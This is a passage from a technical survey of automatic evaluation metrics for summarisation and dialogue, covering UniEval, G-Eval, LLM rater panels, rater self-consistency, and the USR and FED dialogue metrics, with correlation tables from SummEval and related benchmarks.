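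| Question answering | 30,128 | the answer to a general question, usually about a passage | consistency, 0.472 to 0.438 |

The inference, opening-sentence and grammar tasks each helped most with the quality they resemble, and the question-answering task helped with all four. The grammar task's effect was small, perhaps because its dataset is small.

Zhong and colleagues then trained the model on the damaged summaries. Training on all four qualities at once gave a coherence correlation of 0.495, lower than the 0.546 of a model trained on coherence alone. They therefore taught the qualities one after another, in the order coherence, fluency, consistency, relevance. At each step they mixed in 20% of the data from the earlier steps, because neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones. This method, called *continual learning*, raised the coherence correlation to 0.575 and lets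 a developer add a new quality later without starting again. Both stages of training took five hours on two graphics cards.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the order helps because the model learns basic features of language before harder skills. The evidence for this is thin, because the model was trained on coherence before fluency, which is the more basic of the two, and the paper compares this order only with training on everything at once.

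### Results on SummEval

These are the average within-input Spearman correlations with the expert ratings:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, news-tuned | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| UniEval, qualities learned together | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.443 |
| UniEval, one after another | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
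| The same, without intermediate tasks | 0.477 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.395 | 0.422 |

UniEval's average correlation with human judgements is 23% higher than BARTScore's. The gain is largest for coherence (0.127) and smallest for consistency (0.064). Without the intermediate tasks, the coherence gain almost disappears. For relevance, UniEval is no better than CTC (0.428), an earlier set of metrics with a separate evaluator for each quality.

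Zhong and colleagues give no confidence intervals. UniEval's lead over BARTScore is several times larger than the gains from GPTScore's instructions, but it was measured on the same 16 systems and 100 articles as most other results in this field.

UniEval's Kendall's τ is 0.442 for coherence and 0.371 for both consistency and fluency, but ties in the human ratings hold down the last two figures. UniEval reaches about 47% of the highest τb that the ties allow (calculated earlier) for coherence, 54% for fluency and 65% for consistency. *HypoEval* (2025), a later method for LLM raters, also did worse on SummEval's consistency and fluency ratings, and its developers suspect the cause is the same bunching of scores near 5.

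The consistency version of UniEval also did well on the QAGS factual accuracy ratings. On CNN/DailyMail its Pearson correlation was 0.682, below BARTScore's 0.735. On XSUM it was 0.461, compared with 0.184 for BARTScore and 0.309 for CTC. UniEval may do better on XSUM because it was trained to reject altered facts and, unlike BARTScore, does not share an underlying model with the system that wrote the summaries. XSUM's one-sentence summaries also differ in style from UniEval's training data, so this result is more convincing than another success on CNN/DailyMail would be.

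### Does each score measure its own quality?

A metric can correlate well with coherence ratings simply because it detects good summaries in general. Zhong and colleagues supply a way to check this. They compared each single-quality version of UniEval with the human ratings of all four qualities:

| Version trained on | Coherence ratings | Consistency ratings | Fluency ratings | Relevance ratings |
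|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |

Human ratings of each quality correlate most strongly with scores from the version trained on that quality, but for coherence the margin is only 0.003. The relevance version correlates better with coherence ratings (0.543) than with relevance ratings (0.463). The consistency version is far more selective, correlating at only 0.176 with coherence and relevance ratings.

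Some of this overlap comes from the experts' own ratings. In their paper on WIDAR, a modified version of ROUGE, Jain, Mavi and colleagues (2022) calculated Kendall's τ between the experts' average scores for different qualities. It was 0.53 for coherence and relevance, 0.38 for consistency and fluency, and between 0.23 and 0.27 for the other pairs.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analysed each of the three experts' ratings separately, using methods from educational testing. Each expert's coherence scores correlated with the same expert's relevance scores at a τ of 0.65 to 0.71. The correlation between different experts' coherence scores was not much higher, at 0.69 to 0.81. A statistical model with four separate qualities still fitted the ratings well, so the experts were not simply giving the same mark twice, but coherence and relevance were strongly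 linked in that model too.

Jain and colleagues suggest that repetition explains the link between coherence and relevance, since a summary that repeats itself is less coherent and has less room for important content. When they removed their metric's penalty for repetition, its correlations with both ratings fell. However, its correlations with consistency and fluency fell by an even larger percentage, so the effect was not specific to coherence and relevance. Raters may also find the qualities hard to tell apart. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, tried SummEval's four qualities, found close to zero agreement between annotators, and kept only coherence and consistency.

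A rough calculation shows how much of UniEval's overlap the ratings can explain. If a score reflects only coherence, its correlation with relevance ratings should be about its correlation with coherence ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of ratings. For normally distributed data, a τ of 0.53 corresponds to a Spearman's ρ of about 0.72, a τ of 0.38 to 0.54, and a τ of 0.25 to 0.37. That gives the following comparison:

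| Version trained on | Ratings | Expected from overlap alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Relevance | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Consistency | Fluency | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Relevance | Coherence | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The numbers are approximate, because the ratings have many ties and Jain and colleagues pooled all the summaries instead of comparing them article by article. Still, overlap in the ratings is enough to explain the coherence version's correlation with relevance, but not the relevance version's correlation with coherence.

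The training method probably explains the rest. The bad examples for both qualities contain sentences from other summaries, so both versions learn to detect sentences that do not belong. The reference summary is unlikely to be the cause, since ROUGE-L uses it too and correlates with coherence at only 0.128. Training may also explain the consistency version's extra correlation with fluency, because cutting parts out of a sentence can damage its grammar as well as its facts.

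A developer can therefore treat UniEval's consistency score as separate information, and its fluency score to a lesser extent. When two versions give a summary low scores for coherence and relevance, the scores probably reflect the same fault. Zhong and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for the unified evaluator, which most people use, so it is less clear how distinct its four scores are.

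### Damaged text and real errors

Some of the "bad" labels are wrong. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that deleting an unimportant run of words may leave a fluent sentence, which the training data still mark as disfluent. For example, one training summary in the paper predicts bad weather "until Tuesday at the earliest". Deleting the last three words would make the sentence less informative but leave it grammatical.

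Real errors also differ from manufactured ones. The sentences of the Harry Kane summary described at the start all come from one article but do not connect. UniEval's training data contain no such case, because every incoherent example includes a sentence from another summary. UniEval still gave the Kane summary a coherence score of only 0.04, and its correlation of 0.575 shows that the training carries over to real summaries to some extent. The mismatch is a greater worry when scoring newer systems, which rarely repeat or shuffle words.

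Zhong and colleagues tested how far the method carries over to another task by applying the summary evaluator, without further training, to *data-to-text* generation. The systems they scored had turned database entries about San Francisco restaurants and hotels into sentences. People had rated the sentences for naturalness and for informativeness, meaning whether they contained all the given information. For naturalness, UniEval's question was "Is this a fluent utterance?" For informativeness, it compared the sentence with a reference text. These are the Spearman correlations:

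| Metric | Restaurants, naturalness | Restaurants, informativeness | Hotels, naturalness | Hotels, informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.288 | 0.235 |
| T5 after the intermediate tasks only | 0.348 | 0.180 | 0.310 | 0.181 |
| UniEval, trained for summaries | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.320 | 0.249 |

UniEval's average correlation with human judgements is 0.282, slightly higher than BARTScore's 0.263, but both are low. For naturalness, a model trained without damaged summaries did about as well as the full evaluator, so UniEval's ability to judge fluency outside the news seems to come from the intermediate tasks. Training on damaged summaries helped only with informativeness.

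### News as the training and test subject

UniEval learned from CNN/DailyMail summaries, and SummEval's articles come from the same dataset. DeLucia and Dredze (2025), in *Can one size fit all?*, applied UniEval to summaries of several documents at once, in three fields. They scored the human-written summaries in each dataset, which should all do well:

| Human-written summaries | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency |
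|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Reddit conversations | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

DeLucia and Dredze attribute the low scores on science to the news-only training. A score of 0.66 for fluency is hard to explain in any other way, since researchers wrote these texts for publication. The cause of the low coherence score is less certain, because the "summaries" are the related-work sections of papers, which often move from one cited study to the next, and nobody rated them by hand. Whatever the cause, the low scores are a problem for anyone comparing systems, because summaries from models trained on the science data scored higher than the human originals, averaging 0.78 for fluency and 0.64 for coherence.

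Long sources are also a problem, because the coherence and consistency questions need the source, and several documents together often exceed the model's input limit. A user has to truncate the documents, or score the summary against each one and combine the results. DeLucia and Dredze could not say whether truncating them raises or lowers the scores.

### UniEval as a training target

Because UniEval is inexpensive to run and needs no new human ratings, developers have also used it to train summarisers. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model towards producing outputs that earn a higher reward. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) uses the four UniEval scores as rewards. One of its two methods rewards the model according to whichever score is lowest. The other adjusts the training steps so that improving one quality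 does not undo gains in another.

With the second method, the average UniEval score of a small BART model on CNN/DailyMail rose from 0.867 to 0.891. Its score on QuestEval, which checks whether a summary and its article answer the same questions, fell from 0.594 to 0.556. On summaries of US legislation, both scores rose slightly. The trained model wrote shorter news summaries, which answer fewer questions about the article, and BERTScore went up, so the fall in QuestEval does not prove that the summaries got worse. Still, a UniEval score is weaker evidence of quality for a system trained to raise it.

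Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in a similar way. When UniEval was the only reward, the summaries became drastically shorter. Song and colleagues attribute this to instability in the training algorithm and added a reward for keeping to a normal length. UniEval's design would also lead one to expect shorter summaries, since its coherence, consistency and fluency questions don't cover missing content, and a short summary has less room for errors.

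Their best model averaged 0.943 on CNN/DailyMail, up from 0.879 before training and above GPT-4's 0.921. They conclude that it performs comparably to GPT-4. However, UniEval was both the reward and the main test, so the comparison favours the model trained on it. GPT-4's news summaries also scored only 0.840 on UniEval's consistency measure, while those of PEGASUS, an older summariser tuned on the same dataset, scored 0.939. GPT-4 may have made more factual errors, but UniEval may also give higher scores to summaries that are close in style to its training data, which is another reason for caution.

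### Trained evaluators since UniEval

Later trained evaluators use larger models and human ratings. *X-Eval* (2023) first trains a model to follow instructions for many grading tasks. It then adds the ratings of other qualities to the input as clues, because qualities such as naturalness and engagingness in dialogue tend to go together. Using this overlap may improve the correlation with human ratings for each quality, but it could also make the scores for different qualities harder to tell apart.

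More parameters have not always brought better results. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested current models on SummEval, including M-Prometheus-14B, an LLM with 14 billion parameters that its developers tuned for grading. These are within-input Kendall's τ values, averaged over the four qualities:

| Evaluator | Average τ on SummEval |
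|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-14B | 0.289 |
| UniEval | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.461 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.476 |

UniEval's figure comes from Zhong and colleagues and the others from Li and Chaturvedi, whose models wrote an analysis of each summary before rating it. UniEval had the advantage of training on the same news dataset, and it uses a reference summary for relevance. Even so, UniEval, which dates from 2022 and takes five hours to train, matches GPT-5.4-nano on this benchmark and does much better than a specialised evaluator about 18 times its size. The best general-purpose models score about 0.1 higher than UniEval without any training on damaged summaries.

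## Language models prompted to give ratings

To rate a new quality with UniEval, a developer has to devise a way to damage texts and retrain the model. With an LLM rater, the developer only has to describe the quality, much as SummEval did for its human raters. The best-known rater of this kind is *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which uses two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### How G-Eval scores a summary

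G-Eval rates one quality at a time. For coherence, the prompt contains:

1. a task introduction, which tells the model that it will receive a summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric;
2. SummEval's definition of coherence, with a scale from 1 to 5;
3. evaluation steps;
4. the article and the summary;
5. a form with a blank after the word "Coherence" and a note asking for scores only.

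Liu and colleagues had the model write the evaluation steps itself. They gave it the introduction and the definition, added the heading "Evaluation Steps:" and let it continue. The same steps then go into the prompt for every summary. Liu and colleagues call this automatic chain-of-thought, after the technique of making a model write out its reasoning, but G-Eval writes no reasoning about an individual summary before rating it.

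For coherence, the steps are to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them "in a clear and logical order", and assign a score. Checking coverage is closer to SummEval's relevance than to its coherence, so it makes the coherence score less specific. It may not hurt the correlation with coherence ratings, because the experts' ratings of the two qualities overlap.

Whole-number marks also produce ties, and on some tasks the model gives most texts the same mark, such as a 3. G-Eval therefore averages the possible marks, weighting each by its probability:

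score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Here are two invented summaries of the same article:

| Summary | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 3.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 2.90 |

The most likely mark is 3 for both, so a rater that reported only that mark would tie them. The averages put A ahead.

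GPT-4's output probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings per summary and averaged them. Averaging 20 ratings allows 81 different scores between 1 and 5 instead of five, but it adds sampling error. For summary A, the standard error of the average is about 0.13, so two summaries whose scores differ by 0.1 could easily swap ranks if someone ran the rater again.

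The averaging raised the mean Spearman's ρ over SummEval's four qualities from 0.347 to 0.409 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.519 to 0.536 for GPT-4. Kendall's τ for GPT-4 fell from 0.462 to 0.443. Separating a tied pair enlarges tau-b's denominator whether the new order is right or wrong, so τ falls unless clearly more than half of the separated pairs end up in the right order. Liu and colleagues conclude that ties had inflated the earlier figure. Many of the new, finer differences may also have been noise.

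### G-Eval beside the earlier metrics

These are the SummEval correlations that Liu and colleagues published:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, news-tuned | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| GPTScore, GPT-3.5 | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 |
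| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |

These are all Spearman correlations computed within each input, so they use the same coefficient and grouping. The texts may not be exactly the same, because Fu and colleagues tested GPTScore on a subset of SummEval.

With GPT-4, G-Eval leads UniEval by 0.121 on relevance, even though UniEval is given a reference summary for that quality. It leads by only 0.007 on coherence. The fluency result is uncertain because the published version of *G-Eval* reports 0.506 and the preprint reports 0.455, which would reduce the lead over UniEval from 0.057 to 0.006. Both versions report an overall average of 0.514, but the four published figures average 0.536.

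The GPTScore and G-Eval rows for GPT-3.5 show two ways of using the same model, text-davinci-003. Asking the model for a rating worked about as well as calculating the probability of the summary. It was slightly better for coherence, fluency and relevance, but clearly worse for consistency. Most of G-Eval's advantage over GPTScore therefore comes from GPT-4, not from the rating format.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models whether each summary in the QAGS collection contained a factual inconsistency. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-4's Pearson correlation with the human judgements was 0.631, below both UniEval's and BARTScore's. On the XSUM summaries it was 0.558, about 0.1 above UniEval, the next best. GPT-3.5's correlations were lower, at 0.477 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.211 on XSUM.

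### Which parts of the prompt matter

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the GPT-4 prompt to see what each contributed. Without the generated steps, the Spearman correlations fell by 0.009 to 0.023. Asking only for a score from 1 to 5, with no introduction, definition or steps, lowered them by 0.059 to 0.086. The task introduction and the definition of the quality seem to contribute more than the steps.

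Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined the format of the answer as well. They used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) because few people had access to GPT-4, and averaged 20 answers per summary. These are their pooled Pearson correlations with SummEval's ratings, which are not comparable with the within-input figures above:

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
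|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with generated steps (G-Eval's format) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only, without steps | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The generated steps improved agreement with human ratings on three qualities and reduced it on fluency. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often just paraphrase the definition. Asking for an explanation or an analysis helped more. Asking ChatGPT for an analysis before the score gave a within-input τ of 0.476 on coherence, slightly above the 0.457 that Liu and colleagues published for GPT-4. GPT-4 stayed well ahead on the other three qualities.

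When ChatGPT could answer freely, its correlations with human ratings rose for every quality except relevance, even though it still mostly replied with a single number. Correlations also rose when it gave a score and then explained it. The explanation could not have influenced the score, because the model writes from left to right, so the gain must come from the wording of the prompt. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to justify its score chooses one that is easier to justify, and that such scores tend to be closer to people's, but they did not test this directly.

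G-Eval's format was also sensitive to prompt wording and model settings. When Chiang and Lee added a line telling ChatGPT to act as a human annotator, G-Eval's coherence correlation fell from 0.450 to 0.308. With the same change, the format that asks for analysis before the score fell less, from 0.635 to 0.589. *Temperature* controls how much a model varies its answers. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 cut G-Eval's coherence correlation to 0.356, while the analysis format's was 0.589. Repeated answers are more alike at low temperatures, so averaging them probably breaks fewer ties.

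The prompt also has to match the human raters' instructions. The fluency prompt released with G-Eval used a scale of 1 to 3, whereas SummEval's raters used 1 to 5 and different criteria. Chiang and Lee found that this mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings when ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it, probably because the analysis made it follow the written criteria more closely. They also could not reproduce G-Eval's published figures from its released answers.

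### Comparing summaries in pairs

A model can compare two summaries of the same article and choose the more coherent one, instead of marking one summary at a time. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, did this with eight open models of up to about 9 billion parameters. For each article, every model compared each pair of the 16 summaries in both orders, making 16 × 15 = 240 comparisons for each quality judged.

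Both orders are needed because the models' choices depend on which summary comes first. Suppose a model gives summary A a 0.7 chance of being better when A comes first, but gives B a 0.6 chance when B comes first. The corrected probability for A is the average of 0.7 and 1 − 0.6, or 0.55, so most of the apparent preference for A was an effect of order.

The next step turns the comparisons into a ranking. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each summary a strength s and assumes that

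P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A program then finds the strengths that best fit the comparisons. If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. The fit is never perfect, because a model's choices can be inconsistent, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Adding the same number to the strength of every summary of an article leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so strengths from different articles are not on a common scale. Pairwise comparison can still pick the best summary of an article, but it cannot find a system's weakest outputs across many articles unless it also compares texts from different articles.

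### Combining several models

Qian and colleagues then combined the eight models into what they call a jury. The simplest jury gives every model equal weight. Their own method adds a number σ for each model and divides the difference in strength by it before calculating the probability. A model with a σ of 2 gives A only a 62% chance where one with a σ of 1 gives 73%, so its probabilities carry less information about which summary is better. The program estimates σ together with the strengths, without any human ratings. The within-input Spearman correlations on SummEval were:

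| Rater | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B alone | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.145 | 0.344 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone | 0.612 | 0.449 | 0.402 | 0.553 |
| Eight models, equal weights | 0.539 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.531 |
| Eight models, estimated weights | 0.574 | 0.475 | 0.430 | 0.542 |

The weighted jury averages 0.505, and its best member, Gemma-2-9B, averages 0.504 on its own. The jury's advantage is that it takes no human ratings to find out that Gemma is the best member, or that Llama-3.2-3B is close to useless for consistency. The estimated weights are a reasonable guide to quality, with a Pearson correlation of 0.72 between a model's weight and its agreement with people, though this is based on only eight models. Models get higher weights mainly for rarely contradicting themselves, so the weighting will not correct a bias that most of the jury shares,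 such as consistently favouring longer summaries.

All the methods in this comparison work on pairs, so the results do not show whether the same models would have done worse if they had rated each text directly. The weighted jury comes within 0.01 of G-Eval with GPT-4 on coherence and relevance, using only models that anyone can download.

Adding models helps less when their errors are correlated. If K raters have errors of equal size that correlate at c, the error variance of their average is (1 + (K − 1)c) / K times that of one rater. Averaging seven raters cuts the variance to 14% if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 57% if c is 0.5.

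Srun, Rastin and colleagues (2026), in *MILE-RefHumEval*, averaged direct marks from seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model marked SummEval's summaries without seeing the others' answers. Srun and colleagues report the size of the errors instead of correlations. The table gives the average distance from the human score, with a column added for a program that gives every summary a 5, calculated from the experts' averages:

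| Quality | Seven models | G-Eval, GPT-4 | A 5 for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.55 |
| Consistency | 0.57 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.69 | 2.04 | 0.32 |
| Relevance | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.19 |

Srun and colleagues conclude that their panel is closer to human judgement than G-Eval on every quality. For fluency, most of the gap probably comes from G-Eval's 1-to-3 scale. The experts' average score is 4.68, so a rater that cannot go above 3 will be wrong by at least 1.68 on average. For consistency and fluency, the panel makes larger errors than the program that always answers 5. Small errors are useful to a developer who needs a fixed pass mark, but they don't show that a rater can tell good summaries from bad ones.

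### Small models as raters

Laboratories that pay per token have a reason to use small models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families. Each model marked all 1,600 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5 on the four qualities. The best five had these Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

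| Model | Parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 0.520 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 0.487 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 billion | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.453 |

The figures look similar to G-Eval's, but they are not directly comparable because Laddha and colleagues appear to have computed correlations across all summaries together instead of within each article. The top models had correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 for coherence and 0.36 to 0.42 for fluency.

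Plain Phi-4 did better than both versions that its developers had trained to reason at length. This suggests that longer reasoning does not always bring a model's ratings closer to people's, though it does not contradict Chiang and Lee, who asked a single older model for a short analysis.

Laddha and colleagues also had the models judge whether answers to maths, science and general questions were correct. Phi-4 was right 89.55% of the time, and the best three-model vote reached 89.61%, because the strongest models made most of the same mistakes. These were right-or-wrong verdicts against a known answer, so the result may not carry over to ratings of quality, but it suggests that a panel of similar models may add little.

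Newer commercial models do only slightly better on SummEval. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the models that Li and Chaturvedi tested, has an average τ slightly above the 0.443 to 0.462 that G-Eval with GPT-4 reached three years earlier.

### How often a rater disagrees with itself

An LLM normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can give the same summary a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's α. The tests included SummaC, a collection of summaries with labels for factual consistency, and MT-Bench, where the rater chooses the better of two chatbots' answers:

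| Model | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen3, the steadiest, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

On SummEval, DeepSeek and Qwen3 had fairly high self-agreement on coherence and consistency but very low self-agreement on fluency. Agreement with the experts followed a similar pattern, reaching 0.726 at best for consistency and turning negative for some models on fluency. Nearly all SummEval summaries are fluent, which lowers α and partly explains the fluency results. Six of the eight models in the jury study also did worst on fluency, but the same bunching of human scores lowers those correlations too.

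On SummaC, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen3's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries, from 79.4% to 80.6%. The other two models each gained more than two percentage points. Turning off the randomness makes a model give the same answer every time, but this hides its uncertainty without removing it, and it lowered accuracy slightly for all three models.

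Recent commercial models vary less between runs. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) ran Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 five times each on SummEval. They rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and calculated consistency as 1 minus the average difference between runs. The four models averaged 0.97, so two runs of the same model differed on average by about 0.12 points on the original five-point scale. This measure is not comparable with α because it does not correct for chance, and a model that gave every summary a 4 would score 1.

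Different models disagreed far more, with agreement between pairs averaging 0.84, equivalent to a difference of about 0.64 points on the five-point scale. If a team switches models, systems that previously met a fixed pass mark could therefore fail it.

Nguyen and Ghose reduced the gap by replacing each rating prompt with a checklist of yes-or-no questions and training a small statistical model to turn the answers into a score. Agreement between models rose to 0.96, and the scores came closer to the human ratings. But they trained the statistical model on human ratings of other SummEval summaries, so a developer would have to collect ratings before using the method on a new kind of text. Counting the "yes" answers instead needs no ratings, but it gave larger errors on coherence than the original prompt.

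### Model updates, test data and machine-written text

An LLM rater's results are specific to the model version used. The GPT-3.5 version of G-Eval used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has shut down, so nobody can rerun that part of the study. Liu and colleagues also warn that updates to a model can change its scores, which cannot happen with a downloaded copy of an open model.

SummEval's articles, summaries and human ratings are also all available online, and G-Eval's code repository contains all three, so models trained since their publication may have been trained on them. Wholesale memorisation is unlikely, because no current rater comes near the reliability ceilings of SummEval's expert ratings, but partial exposure could still add a few hundredths to a correlation. Many of the differences between raters are no larger than that, so a lead of a few hundredths on SummEval is weak evidence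 that one model will rate new texts better than another.

LLM raters may also favour text written by other LLMs. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that human judges had already compared. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when the judges preferred the human ones. The differences were small and the judges hardly agreed with one another (α = 0.07), so the evidence is tentative. If the bias is real, tests on SummEval would not detect it, because its summaries come from systems built between 2017 and 2019.

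## Results on dialogue

Reference texts are a poorer guide in dialogue than in summarization, since a remark has many good replies. For the USR study, Mehri and Eskenazi had a person write a new reply to each test conversation, for comparison with the original speaker's reply. On one dataset, the new replies averaged 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality and the originals 4.25. A metric that used the originals as references would mark down the better replies for using different words. Several references per conversation would help, but Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, point out that nobody can collect enough to cover all acceptable replies.

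### The Topical-Chat and PersonaChat ratings

Mehri and Eskenazi released two sets of ratings with USR, one for Topical-Chat, in which pairs of people discuss interesting facts from a supplied list, and one for PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays an assigned character. For each dataset they cut off 60 conversations partway through and collected several possible next replies, 360 in all for Topical-Chat and 300 for PersonaChat.

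Six dialogue researchers did the rating, with three scoring each reply. They first rated a small batch, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. The table shows the scale for each quality and the average Spearman correlation between two raters:

| Quality | Scale | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0 to 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Natural | 1 to 3 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
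| Maintains context | 1 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 1 to 3 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses knowledge | 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | 1 to 5 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

"Maintains context" is the quality that later papers call coherence. The figure for understandability on PersonaChat is probably low because nearly every reply is understandable, so the ratings vary little, as with fluency in SummEval.

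Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to these figures, as earlier for SummEval, gives reliability ceilings for an average of three raters. On Topical-Chat the ceiling is about 0.89 for maintaining context and 0.86 for naturalness. On PersonaChat it is 0.75 for understandability.

The replies rated for Topical-Chat also come from an unusual mix of sources. All the machine replies come from a single neural model, using four different rules for choosing the next word. Their average overall scores run from 2.29 to 2.76, at least two points below the average for the new human replies. When Mehri and Eskenazi tested metrics, they left out the original speakers' replies, because some metrics use those as references, but kept the new human ones as a fifth "system". That system accounts for over three-quarters of the variance between the five averages, both for overall quality and for maintaining context.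 A metric can therefore do well on Topical-Chat largely by recognising human writing.

### How USR computes a score

USR combines three sub-metrics, all based on RoBERTa, a language model that guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

1. The *word-probability* sub-metric hides each word of the reply in turn and records how probable RoBERTa considers the true word, given the conversation and the rest of the reply. It adds up the logarithms without dividing by the number of words, so length affects the result.
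2. The *context* sub-metric is a version of RoBERTa trained to tell the real next reply in a conversation from one drawn at random. Its score is the probability that the reply is the real one.
3. The *fact* sub-metric works in the same way but sees only the fact that the reply should use.

The context sub-metric is also used to measure how interesting a reply is. A reply such as "I agree" fits almost anywhere, so in training it appears both as a real reply and as a random one, and the model should learn to give it a probability of about 0.5. A reply that fits only its own conversation should score higher.

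Mehri and Eskenazi compute USR's overall score with a regression. They fitted it to predict the raters' overall mark from their marks for the five qualities, then replaced the human marks with the sub-metrics' scores. The sub-metrics need no human ratings, but Mehri and Eskenazi used the same ratings to fit the regression, choose the best sub-metric for each quality and test USR. USR's published correlations are therefore somewhat optimistic.

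On Topical-Chat, USR's combined score had a pooled Spearman correlation of 0.42 with overall quality, against 0.39 for METEOR, a reference-based metric. For maintaining context, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.30. The gap for maintaining context was much larger on PersonaChat, at 0.53 against 0.26. USR's headline result for PersonaChat, a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with overall quality, is wrong. Two results tables in the paper have the Spearman and Pearson headings swapped, and 0.48 is the Pearson correlation of the context sub-metric alone. The Spearman correlation with overall quality is 0.41 for the combined score and 0.61 for the context sub-metric.

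Mehri and Eskenazi also report a system-level Spearman correlation of 1.0 on both datasets. PersonaChat has only four systems, one of them human, so a random ordering would match the human ranking one time in 24. A count of words shared with the reference text, which they dismiss as a metric, also scored 1.0 there.

### The FED ratings and metric

FED, short for "fine-grained evaluation of dialog", names both a metric and a set of human ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi published in the same year. The set covers 124 conversations in which a person talks to another person or to one of two chatbots, Mitsuku or Google's Meena. Raters judged single replies on eight qualities, such as relevance, specificity and fluency, and whole conversations on ten, including coherence, consistency and depth. They also gave overall marks. Coherence is defined differently again here, as how well the chatbot keeps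 the conversation flowing from start to finish.

The FED metric scores what someone might say next. It uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions, and a list of reactions for each quality. For interest, a positive reaction is "Wow that is really interesting." and a negative one is "That's really boring." The formula, as Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, give it, is

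score = L(positive reaction | conversation) − L(negative reaction | conversation)

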